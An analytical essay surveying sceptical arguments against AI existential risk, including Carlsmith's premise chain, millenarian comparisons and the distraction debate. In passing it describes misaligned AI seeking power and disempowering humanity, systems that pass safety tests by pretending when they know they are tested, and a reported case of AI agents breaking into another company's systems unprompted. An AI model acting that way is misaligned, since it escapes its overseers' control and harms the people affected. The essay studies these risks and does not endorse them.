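# Sceptical arguments against expecting existential catastrophe from advanced AI

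## What is being forecast, and what a sceptic can deny

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. Some researchers and forecasters put the chance at ten per cent or more, and others think estimates that high are badly mistaken. An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters, however large, because it is permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, uses "catastrophic" for events that strike roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery. One of its examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. Survivors of a plague can learn from it and do better next time, which an existential catastrophe would not allow.

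Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ a good deal, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless we know which definition the forecaster used. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a while and then, once it had gathered enough influence, pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm everyone else. Grey and Segerie list two other ways AI could do great damage: misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, and systemic risk, where harm builds up from the way AI fits into economies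 and governments even though no single system misbehaves.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The term is handy but easy to misuse, because two people's figures are comparable only if they cover the same outcome, causes and period. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander set his own earlier figure of 33% for extinction by AI alone, with no date, beside the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for extinction from all causes by 2100.

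### The chain of premises

The case for serious risk depends on several claims, all of which must be true: developers will soon build very capable systems; some of these systems will have aims that conflict with human ones; those systems will gain power, because power helps with almost any aim (the thesis of "instrumental convergence"); nobody will stop them in time; and the resulting loss will be permanent.

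In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this into six premises and gave each a probability. His premises concern systems with three properties: they beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Such systems need not be superintelligent. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

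| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
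| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit the premises exactly.

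Carlsmith's reasons for the two figures of 40% matter most, since changes to those premises could alter the total most. On the third premise, he expects full control over a system's aims to be very difficult when training selects for good behaviour and the aims themselves are hard to see. But he also thinks that strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a great deal, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but it would need to know what it is and when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps his premises onto plainer claims, lists that kind of awareness as a separate precondition. On the fifth premise, Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. Smaller failures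 would probably come first and provoke recalls, laws and perhaps international bans. He weighs this against competition, since a cautious developer who pays for safety may fall behind one who doesn't.

Carlsmith needs the sixth premise because he follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and someone might think that a future run by AI systems would be good. Anyone who counts the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can set this premise to 100%, which barely changes the overall probability.

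Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, to about 2.6%. Doubling the third, from 40% to 80%, doubles the total to 10.3%. Small changes compound quickly when they all go the same way. With the first five premises at 80, 90, 50, 70 and 45%, the total is 10.8%, and with 50, 70, 30, 60 and 35% it is 2.1%. No premise in either list has moved by more than 15 points, but the totals differ by a factor of five. Carlsmith's own low and high values give totals of about 0.1% and about 40%, and he admits that even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without changing the six published figures. Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about remedies, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

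### Does the chain make the risk look too small?

Multiplying enough fractions together makes any conclusion look unlikely. People who think the 5% is too low call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith lists three ways it can happen. A forecaster may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when judging a later one, and so count the same doubt twice. The conclusion may be true even if some premise is false. And people tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get past 53% with six premises, or past 35% with ten.

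In the forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger argued that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, whereas to him the world looked headed for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. If the claim were true, he argued, careful study should not leave someone about 94% sure that it was false, and an error that large suggests a fault in the method. He granted that some claims do deserve a low probability because they are long conjunctions, just as nobody expects to draw the one magenta ball from an urn of seventeen colours.

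Carlsmith tested his own figure by cutting the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is weak reassurance, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Shah's similar answer doesn't show that the method is sound either, since he used the same six premises. Another participant in the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thread offered a better defence, pointing out that good forecasters break questions up on purpose. People who hear of a border clash overestimate the chance of war, and asking what would have to happen in between lowers their estimate. The same commenter warned of the opposite mistake, in which people list several routes to an outcome, judge each of them not too improbable, and start to see the outcome as nearly certain.

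People who reverse the argument can make the same mistake. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the six premises describe how humanity might fall into catastrophe, when they could describe how it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review relates this to Nate Soares's objection that the risk is more naturally a matter of "or" than of "and". Suppose that humanity survives only if five separate things all go right, each with a probability of 80%. Its chance of survival is then 33%, which makes p(doom) 67%. Avoiding extreme probabilities for the individual steps therefore lowers p(doom) in the first framing but raises it in the second. Which framing fits depends partly on whether a single working safeguard is enough or all of them have to hold.

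There is also the plain matter of other routes. Carlsmith left out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, including those in which AI hands too much power to the wrong people. If misuse and systemic failure each added an independent 3%, his 5.1% would become nearly 11%. (The 3% is invented, to show the size of the effect.)

A chain can also contain alternative routes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) sets out six conditions for a "fast takeoff", in which a superintelligent system gains world-shaping power within minutes to a couple of weeks, and describes three ways to meet them. The system might already have the knowledge it needs, with only a thin barrier of permissions keeping it from something very dangerous. It might do everything digitally, where trial and error is quick. Or it might have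 to invent new physical technology, in which case Luuk thinks a fast takeoff fails, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter. In his simulation, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. He had set each physical test to be a hundred times slower, so the gap mostly reflects that assumption. His reasoning is still sound within its limits, but it leaves the digital route open, as he acknowledges, and a sceptic who closes one route removes only that route's share of the risk.

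### It won't happen, it won't happen soon, it isn't the priority

People who call themselves sceptics about AI doom may mean any of these, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A sceptic who holds that catastrophe will never happen must assign at least one premise a probability close to zero, whatever the date. Grace collected arguments that give this view some support. Useful systems might pursue goals as a good thermostat does, without seeking every means to achieve them, and buyers might prefer such systems. Developers might not need to match human values exactly, since humans differ among themselves, and machine learning may get close enough. Programs that learned to generate faces from examples, for instance, rarely omit the nose. Grace adds that human power comes less from individual brains than from what a society stores and shares. A Stone Age genius might struggle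 all day to get a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with John von Neumann working on it. Finally, she objects that the whole argument would also apply to corporations, which are powerful, goal-directed and imperfectly aligned with everyone else, yet have not destroyed the world.

These are good objections, but some have aged better than others. Grace imagined an economy that mostly wanted systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output and don't try to bring anything about. By 2026 Luuk described the rapid deployment of agents that browse the web, call tools and execute code on their own. The points about values and social power don't depend on whether AI systems are agents, and have held up better. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could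 think it overwhelmingly likely. Her objections support a lower estimate of the risk but fall some way short of showing that it is zero.

A sceptic who says "not soon" is disputing the first premise and its date. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls that his old team summarised the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Someone who rejects "soon" can still accept "bad". If the probability of the first premise fell from 65% to 10%, the total for 2070 would drop below 1%, but the other five figures would still imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe once such systems became feasible. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the answer, and he says later dates would raise his estimate. Delay may also do some good by giving researchers longer to work on alignment.

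The third position is that some risk exists but reducing it should not come first. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. However high or low the probability, though, the priority also depends on whether any available measure would reduce the risk, and what else the same money and attention could do. Carlsmith expressly leaves those questions aside. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers favour preventing unlikely disasters alongside dealing with present harms, because such a loss would be irreversible, and that people disagree about the balance.

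Sceptics can either deny a premise in the chain or question people's grounds for believing the premises.

- Those who said in 2025 that AI progress had stalled were denying the first premise, at least for the near future.
- The view of AI as a normal technology bears chiefly on the fifth premise, since slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, would give people time to notice failures and correct them.
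- A modest measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would count against recursive self-improvement (AI systems' developing better AI systems, which then do the same), and so against the fear that events will outrun correction.
- Critics who check the AI 2027 scenario against events are testing its dates, and with them the word "soon".
- The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his exchange with Alexander, disputes the step from intelligence to harmful aims and the pursuit of power, which is the matter of premises two to four.
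- The comparison with millenarian movements, which expect the present order to end soon in a total transformation, leaves every premise standing and questions why people believe them, including the Anthropic staff who gave warnings in September 2026.
- The record of failed doomsday predictions supplies a reason to distrust forecasts of this type before looking at their details, a doubt that Carlsmith shares about his own scenario.
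- Forecasting tournaments and surveys challenge the authority of the high numbers, because well-informed people go on disagreeing about them: for FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them forecasters with a proven record, and eleven people who were seriously concerned.

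## The comparison with millenarian movements

Millenarianism is the expectation that the present order will soon give way to a wholly different one. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but historians use it much more widely. In a 1999 history of the subject, Frederic Baumgartner applies it to any belief in a coming change to society after which everything will be different. The *Oxford Handbook of New Religious Movements* notes a slight distinction between "millennialism", in which a better age arrives peacefully, and "millenarianism", in which it arrives through destruction. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) uses both definitions and argues that warnings about AI belong with the destructive kind.

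### The Millerites

William Miller, a Baptist farmer in Low Hampton, New York, predicted that Christ would return and the world would burn in 1843. He based this on a verse in the Book of Daniel that says a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the cleansing to mean Christ's return and the burning of the world, and each day to mean a year. He counted from 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes let the Jews restore Jerusalem.

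He started preaching in 1831. The movement grew quickly after 1840, when a Boston minister named Joshua Himes took over the publicity, founded newspapers and put on large camp meetings. Estimates of the following vary a good deal, but 50,000 is a common one. Miller disliked naming a day. Pressed to be more exact, he said that the end would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844, and when the second date went by he publicly confessed his error while still expecting the end at any moment. Another preacher, Samuel Snow, then recalculated from the Jewish Day of Atonement and settled on 22 October 1844. Miller accepted the new date only about two weeks beforehand. By then some farmers had left their crops in the ground, some shopkeepers had closed their shops, and believers were paying off debts and giving away their goods. (The story that they waited on rooftops in white robes is probably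 a legend.)

Nothing happened, and believers who had sat up together wept through the night. Their successors still call it the Great Disappointment. Many left the movement, and some joined the Shakers, a celibate sect who taught that the second coming had already taken place. Miller and Himes met other leaders at Albany in the spring of 1845 and continued to expect Christ's return soon, as Miller did until his death in 1849. A small group decided instead that Snow's date was correct but that he had mistaken the event, and that on 22 October Christ had entered the innermost room of a sanctuary in heaven, where nobody on earth could have seen him. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that group. It was organised in 1863 and now has more than 20 million members.

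Miller was neither stupid nor dishonest, and anyone who accepted his starting date and his rule that a prophetic day stands for a year could check his sum. But he had no reason outside the text to think that such a count governs events. He did risk being proved wrong, because he gave his prediction a deadline. The doctrine of the heavenly sanctuary removed that risk for his successors. For AI forecasts too, it matters whether anything independent supports them and whether the forecaster would ever have to admit being wrong.

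### How scholars of religion compare them

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gave the comparison its best-known form in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both with "Apocalyptic AI" in the title. He read popular science by roboticists and inventors such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and found in it the outline of Jewish and Christian apocalypse. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, quote his four-part definition of apocalypticism: a view of the world as split between two opposed principles, a sense of alienation that makes the split worse, a radically new world that abolishes the split, and purified bodies for the people who live there. All four parts appear in Moravec and Kurzweil, who describe the mind as trapped in a frail body and expect people to escape by moving into machines.

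But Geraci was describing enthusiasts who looked forward to a digital heaven. Later writers have applied his comparison to people who expect AI to kill them, and it fits this group less well.

The anthropologist Beth Singler observed both moods first-hand. At a small transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard speakers propose ending suffering through technology and leaving the Earth. She also studied the reaction to "Roko's basilisk" on LessWrong, the forum that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In 2010, a forum member argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have reason to punish, in simulation, everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the argument because it had distressed some readers. The argument closely resembles religion, with a vengeful judge, an afterlife and a duty that binds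 only those who have heard the message. Forum members noticed the resemblance themselves and compared the argument with Pascal's wager. The basilisk was a fringe idea, though, and few arguments for AI risk rest on anything like it.

Thelot's version is the most systematic. It divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a crisis in which humanity may perish, a rescue from above, and utopia. In the AI version, people live in imperfect bodies, futurists announce superintelligence, workers lose their jobs, a misaligned system threatens everyone, a few engineers rescue humanity by solving alignment, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot also asks who gets saved, and suspects it will be those with enough money to buy their way in. Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of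 repressed ancient anxieties.

Lagerkvist and colleagues prefer the term "prophetic memory", meaning a shared template from the Hebrew Bible that speakers follow without knowing it. They read posts, interviews, books and press reports featuring figures such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They compare Harari's fear that AI could leave the universe in utter darkness with Jeremiah's vision of a ruined earth under heavens without light. They acknowledge that, unlike the Hebrew prophets, who spoke on behalf of a god, the AI prophets cite no divine source.

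Their method shows that this language exists but provides little evidence of how common it is. They searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", chose people who were prominent in the press in 2023, and worked outwards from there. They say they did not aim to be comprehensive. This search will miss technical reports on the same subject that do not use such words.

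The template is also very flexible. Altman's guess in 2022 that somebody would soon challenge Google in search counts as prophetic speech, partly because he talks about what "we'll see in the coming years". Harari's denial that he is a prophet counts as another parallel, because Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count, it is hard to see what wouldn't. Lagerkvist and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that the important thing is who is speaking, since the public treats technology executives, unlike ordinary people, as seers. That's fair, but how the public treats executives has no bearing on whether they have good reasons for what they predict.

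### Four parallels, checked against the forecasters

The most widely read recent warnings came from inside the industry. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*,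 he rated the risk from current models as low but said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

**Imminence.** The parallel is strong, at least in mood. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic talked of an "endgame" and agreed that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Yudkowsky said in 2024 that the time remaining looked more like five years than fifty, though it could be two or ten. Others allow much longer. Carlsmith's chain of premises led to an estimate of about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

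The larger difference is that the people warning of AI catastrophe state probabilities. A Millerite who gave 22 October a 10% chance would still have harvested his potatoes. If Hubinger's figure is only slightly above 10%, he gives humanity a nearly 90% chance of surviving the decade. His claim is therefore more modest than Miller's, but also much harder to refute, because he himself would consider ten years without catastrophe the most likely outcome. Miller's prediction was better in that respect, since it could be checked on a fixed date.

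Altman wrote in 2022 that people could cure all diseases, colonise space and build new realities, which resembles the total transformation that millenarian movements expect. The comparison fails for those who fear extinction. In millenarian belief, the catastrophe brings about the better world, and Thelot attributes the same logic to AI pessimists, saying they see doom as necessary for paradise to arrive. But when Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that everyone will die if developers go ahead, he described no better world to follow. Many worried researchers also hope for great abundance, but they see it as an alternative to extinction and would gladly have it without any catastrophe.

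The comparison fits the laboratories uncomfortably well on one point, the belief in a chosen few who see the catastrophe coming. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior its employees were, the more concerned they tended to be. Coxon described a company whose staff believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the dangerous thing themselves. He called this a hubristic gamble, so the charge of messianism came from the man giving the warning as well as from his critics. People who work on a technology usually learn of its faults before everyone else, so early knowledge isn't suspicious in itself, but it becomes suspicious when outsiders can't check it.

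Millenarian movements usually promise to save the faithful and condemn the rest. *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, a Religion News Service commentary by Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School, argues that predictions of AI doom also make escape conditional: believers escape if they are faithful, and humanity escapes if it aligns AI. But a Millerite believed he could be saved while his neighbour burned, whereas predictions of AI doom, apart from Roko's basilisk, do not set aside a group to be saved. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the people who had warned of it, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* emphasises the children who had no say in the matter.

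Some parts of the AI debate do, then, resemble millenarian movements. The promise of abundance and the sense of mission inside the laboratories resemble them more closely than the prediction of extinction does.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

A likeness does not refute anything until someone adds an argument. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that replies to critics of this kind, quotes some who said that claims of existential risk *Big bang, low bar* "sound closer to a religion than research". Spelled out, the reasoning might go like this:

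1. The belief that AI may soon end human history closely resembles earlier millenarian beliefs.
2. The best explanation of the resemblance is a common cause, such as an inherited story or a need for meaning in troubled times.
3. That cause leads people to such beliefs whether or not disaster is really coming.
4. The fact that people hold the belief is therefore no evidence that it is true.
5. Believers have no other good evidence for it.
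6. The belief is therefore unsupported, and governments should not act on it.

This is a debunking argument, which attributes a belief to causes that have nothing to do with evidence. Past failed predictions, including the more than 200 dated ones on a list Thelot cites, support the third step.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because a true warning of a great danger would also have most of Thelot's stages. Somebody notices a threat, somebody announces it, things get worse, survival becomes uncertain, and a remedy either works or fails. Thelot illustrates the scheme with an asteroid that scientists deflect at the last second. Astronomers who had really found such an asteroid would tell the same story, and its likeness to the Book of Revelation would be no reason to doubt them.

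Even if the first four steps hold, they establish less than critics often suppose. To use invented numbers, suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% before learning what researchers think. If researchers are three times as likely to be alarmed when the danger is real as when it isn't, learning of their alarm should raise the estimate to about 5.8%. If a critic then shows that they would have been equally alarmed either way, the estimate returns to 2%. It doesn't fall to zero, because a belief with a bad origin may still be true, and arguing that a claim is false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

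Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, points out that the ancient Stoics believed in recurring ends of the world, and that familiarity with their ideas, through Seneca, almost certainly led astronomers after Newton to ask whether the solar system was stable. Mathematicians took the worry seriously despite its origin in an ancient doctrine. They worked on the problem for much of the eighteenth century, developed new techniques and found the planets more stable than people had feared. Schliesser sees plenty of secularised Christianity in today's fears about AI, but he uses the Stoics to show that a scientific expectation of catastrophe need not come from Christianity.

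The origin of a belief matters when someone has little other evidence. Most readers of Hubinger's post could not evaluate his reasons and learned only that a well-placed expert was frightened. They can reasonably ask what frightens experts, and whether experts would be frightened even if the danger were not real. The origin also matters when a belief rests on judgement. Nobody can derive "more than 10%" from data the way an astronomer derives an orbit, and a researcher who had spent years among colleagues who talked of endgames might well settle on a higher number than they would have elsewhere. The debunking argument is therefore better at casting doubt on particular probabilities than at refuting the reasoning behind them.

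### What the believers can answer

Believers will deny the fifth step. They can say that their forecasts rest on trends anyone can check, such as how difficult the tasks AI systems complete are and how fast that difficulty is rising. Those measurements could have come out differently, and some people thought in 2025 that they had, whereas Miller's starting date of 457 BC was fixed. According to the second set of reports on Coxon's departure, he also pointed to an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to, and called such events warning shots.

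Miller's followers also had signs, and were much impressed by the meteor storm of November 1833. But meteors have no known connection with a date calculated from the Book of Daniel, whereas an AI agent that breaks into computers on its own is at least a small instance of what the pessimists predict. Such a break-in is still far from extinction, as Coxon acknowledged when he told CNN that current models pose no such risk. The trends can show that systems are rapidly getting more capable, but not that a superintelligent system would want to harm anybody or that human extinction would follow. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that believers have no evidence, but it does little to support the more disputed parts of their case.

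Many worried people also came from outside the movement. Hinton had spent his career developing neural networks, and in 2023 he said that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and switch the computers off. By 2023 he too was speaking of existential risk, although his concern was deliberate misuse. These changes of mind deserve some weight, because both men knew the subject and had good reasons, including financial ones, to keep their earlier views. But they did not reach their new views fully independently, because the arguments had been circulating for years. Miller's converts also came from many churches, so recruitment from outside is little evidence that a movement is right unless the recruits knew something that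 would have let them spot a mistake.

Disbelief in AI catastrophe can also be explained by psychological causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined why warnings of extinction by AI have failed to produce sustained public pressure. The barriers they list include people's wish to avoid thinking about death and their habit of underestimating exponential growth. A believer could use these to argue that sceptics expect life to go on as usual only because they dislike contemplating the alternative and misjudge exponential growth. This argument would be no better than dismissing believers as millenarians. The expectation of utopia can be explained away too, probably more easily, since Geraci found the hope of perfected bodies and endless plenty in his texts. If every position can be traced to a discreditable cause, the causes roughly cancel out,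 and the premises still have to be debated.

### Does the industry profit from fear?

Another version of the argument attributes the warnings to commercial interest rather than ancient anxiety. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* on 7 October 2026, complained that journalists had reported Coxon's and Hubinger's claims while hardly asking where they came from. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so that the product's danger is taken as proof of their genius. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging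 could be "PR and marketing", with Anthropic and OpenAI both approaching public listings.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had made the case at greater length in their book *The AI Con*. According to Johnson's commentary, they accept that some people who sign statements about extinction are sincere, but argue that others warn of AI's danger to advertise its power, and so attract investors to their companies or funds to their research centres. Johnson adds the example of a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon promotes its assistant, Alexa+, by showing it killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

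The joke shows that a company can sell things by playing with the fear of AI, but it doesn't show that serious warnings bring in money. Lagerkvist and colleagues say that apocalyptic stories seem to attract investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but finds no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time. The industry may have amplified the warnings, but they are older than the firms now supposed to profit from them. As Ball himself says, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in a 2014 book, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

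The conduct of the people giving the warnings is relevant because someone who is merely selling something will not usually give up money to say it. Coxon insisted that his statement was "not a marketing stunt". Better evidence is NDTV's report in September 2026 that he had left before his equity vested. Hinton gave up his position at Google in 2023, mainly so that he could criticise freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares away.) Hubinger kept his job, but shortly before an expected listing he told the public that his employer had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, which would be a poor way to promote the company.

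Some of the warnings come with proposals that would reduce sales across the industry. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced development. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and governments may never act on it, so it is weaker evidence than a resignation. Still, people who wanted only to inflate the value of their shares could have asked for something less likely to lower it.

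Swoboda and colleagues add that companies with a dangerous product have usually played down the danger, as the tobacco and energy industries did. They cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to the American financial regulator, which alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A firm that profited from fear would have less reason to use such agreements. AI companies probably have incentives in both directions, since an executive gains by telling investors that his technology will be immensely powerful but loses if regulators take the implied danger seriously.

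None of this rebuts Ball's subtler suggestion that the technology companies have told the myth so successfully that they now believe it. Sacrifices show that people are sincere, and Miller's followers made sacrifices too. If Ball is right about this, the commercial argument becomes a version of the earlier debunking argument, with company culture in place of inherited religion. It would give outsiders a reason to trust Hubinger's number less, but they would still need to look at his reasons before calling it wrong.

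### The Distraction Argument

A related complaint would apply even if every warning were honest. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of a future AI doomsday draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. This complaint is mainly about priorities rather than about how likely a catastrophe is.

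Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument formally, with two premises. The first is that talking about existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, companies steer public debate towards future risks, and politicians draft laws for future systems. The second is that if these effects occur, they distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

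They judged the argument largely unsupported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several laws against deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches and funding, had held steady or grown. They also denied that attention is a fixed quantity, since a law that deals with present harms may help with future ones.

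This evidence shows that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Most of the examples are also American and date from 2024 or earlier. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might think useless. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. As explained above, this is not an objection to the paper's reasoning.

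*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that directly tested whether such stories distract individual people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They divided participants into groups that read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

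Headlines about extinction did make people take existential risk more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The Distraction Argument predicts that concern about immediate harms should fall at the same time. These are the effects of the extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
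|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values are adjusted, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance. Only one figure in the table points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The near miss alone is not a good reason to discount this result, but the third study, which was larger, repeated the test and found a small difference in the opposite direction.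 In that study, people in all three groups and the control group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

So five alarming headlines don't seem to make people forget about bias and misinformation. Years of them might, but an experiment of this sort couldn't detect that. It also doesn't test the version of the complaint that critics such as Gebru care about most, which is about what companies, regulators and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction, setting the experiments beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented social and environmental harms out of view. To settle the matter, someone would have to find out how ministries have used their limited staff and how parliaments have used their limited time.

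## The record of failed doomsday predictions

Thelot cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions that set a date for the end of the world. The simplest argument against predictions of AI doom is that they will probably fail too. Unlike the debunking argument, it doesn't depend on a theory of why people believe in doom. Someone who has watched a tipster back 200 losing horses can ignore his next tip without knowing how he chooses them. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post on how to rebut the argument, concedes that it is technically valid but calls it weak because it naively extends a past trend.

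Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession converts such a record into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 200 predictions and no successes, that is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Laplace started by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then gave more weight to the rates that fit the record better. A success rate of 10% would produce 200 straight failures less than once in a billion tries, whereas a rate of 1% would do so about 13% of the time. Very low rates therefore get most of the weight, and the weighted average of all the rates is 1/202.

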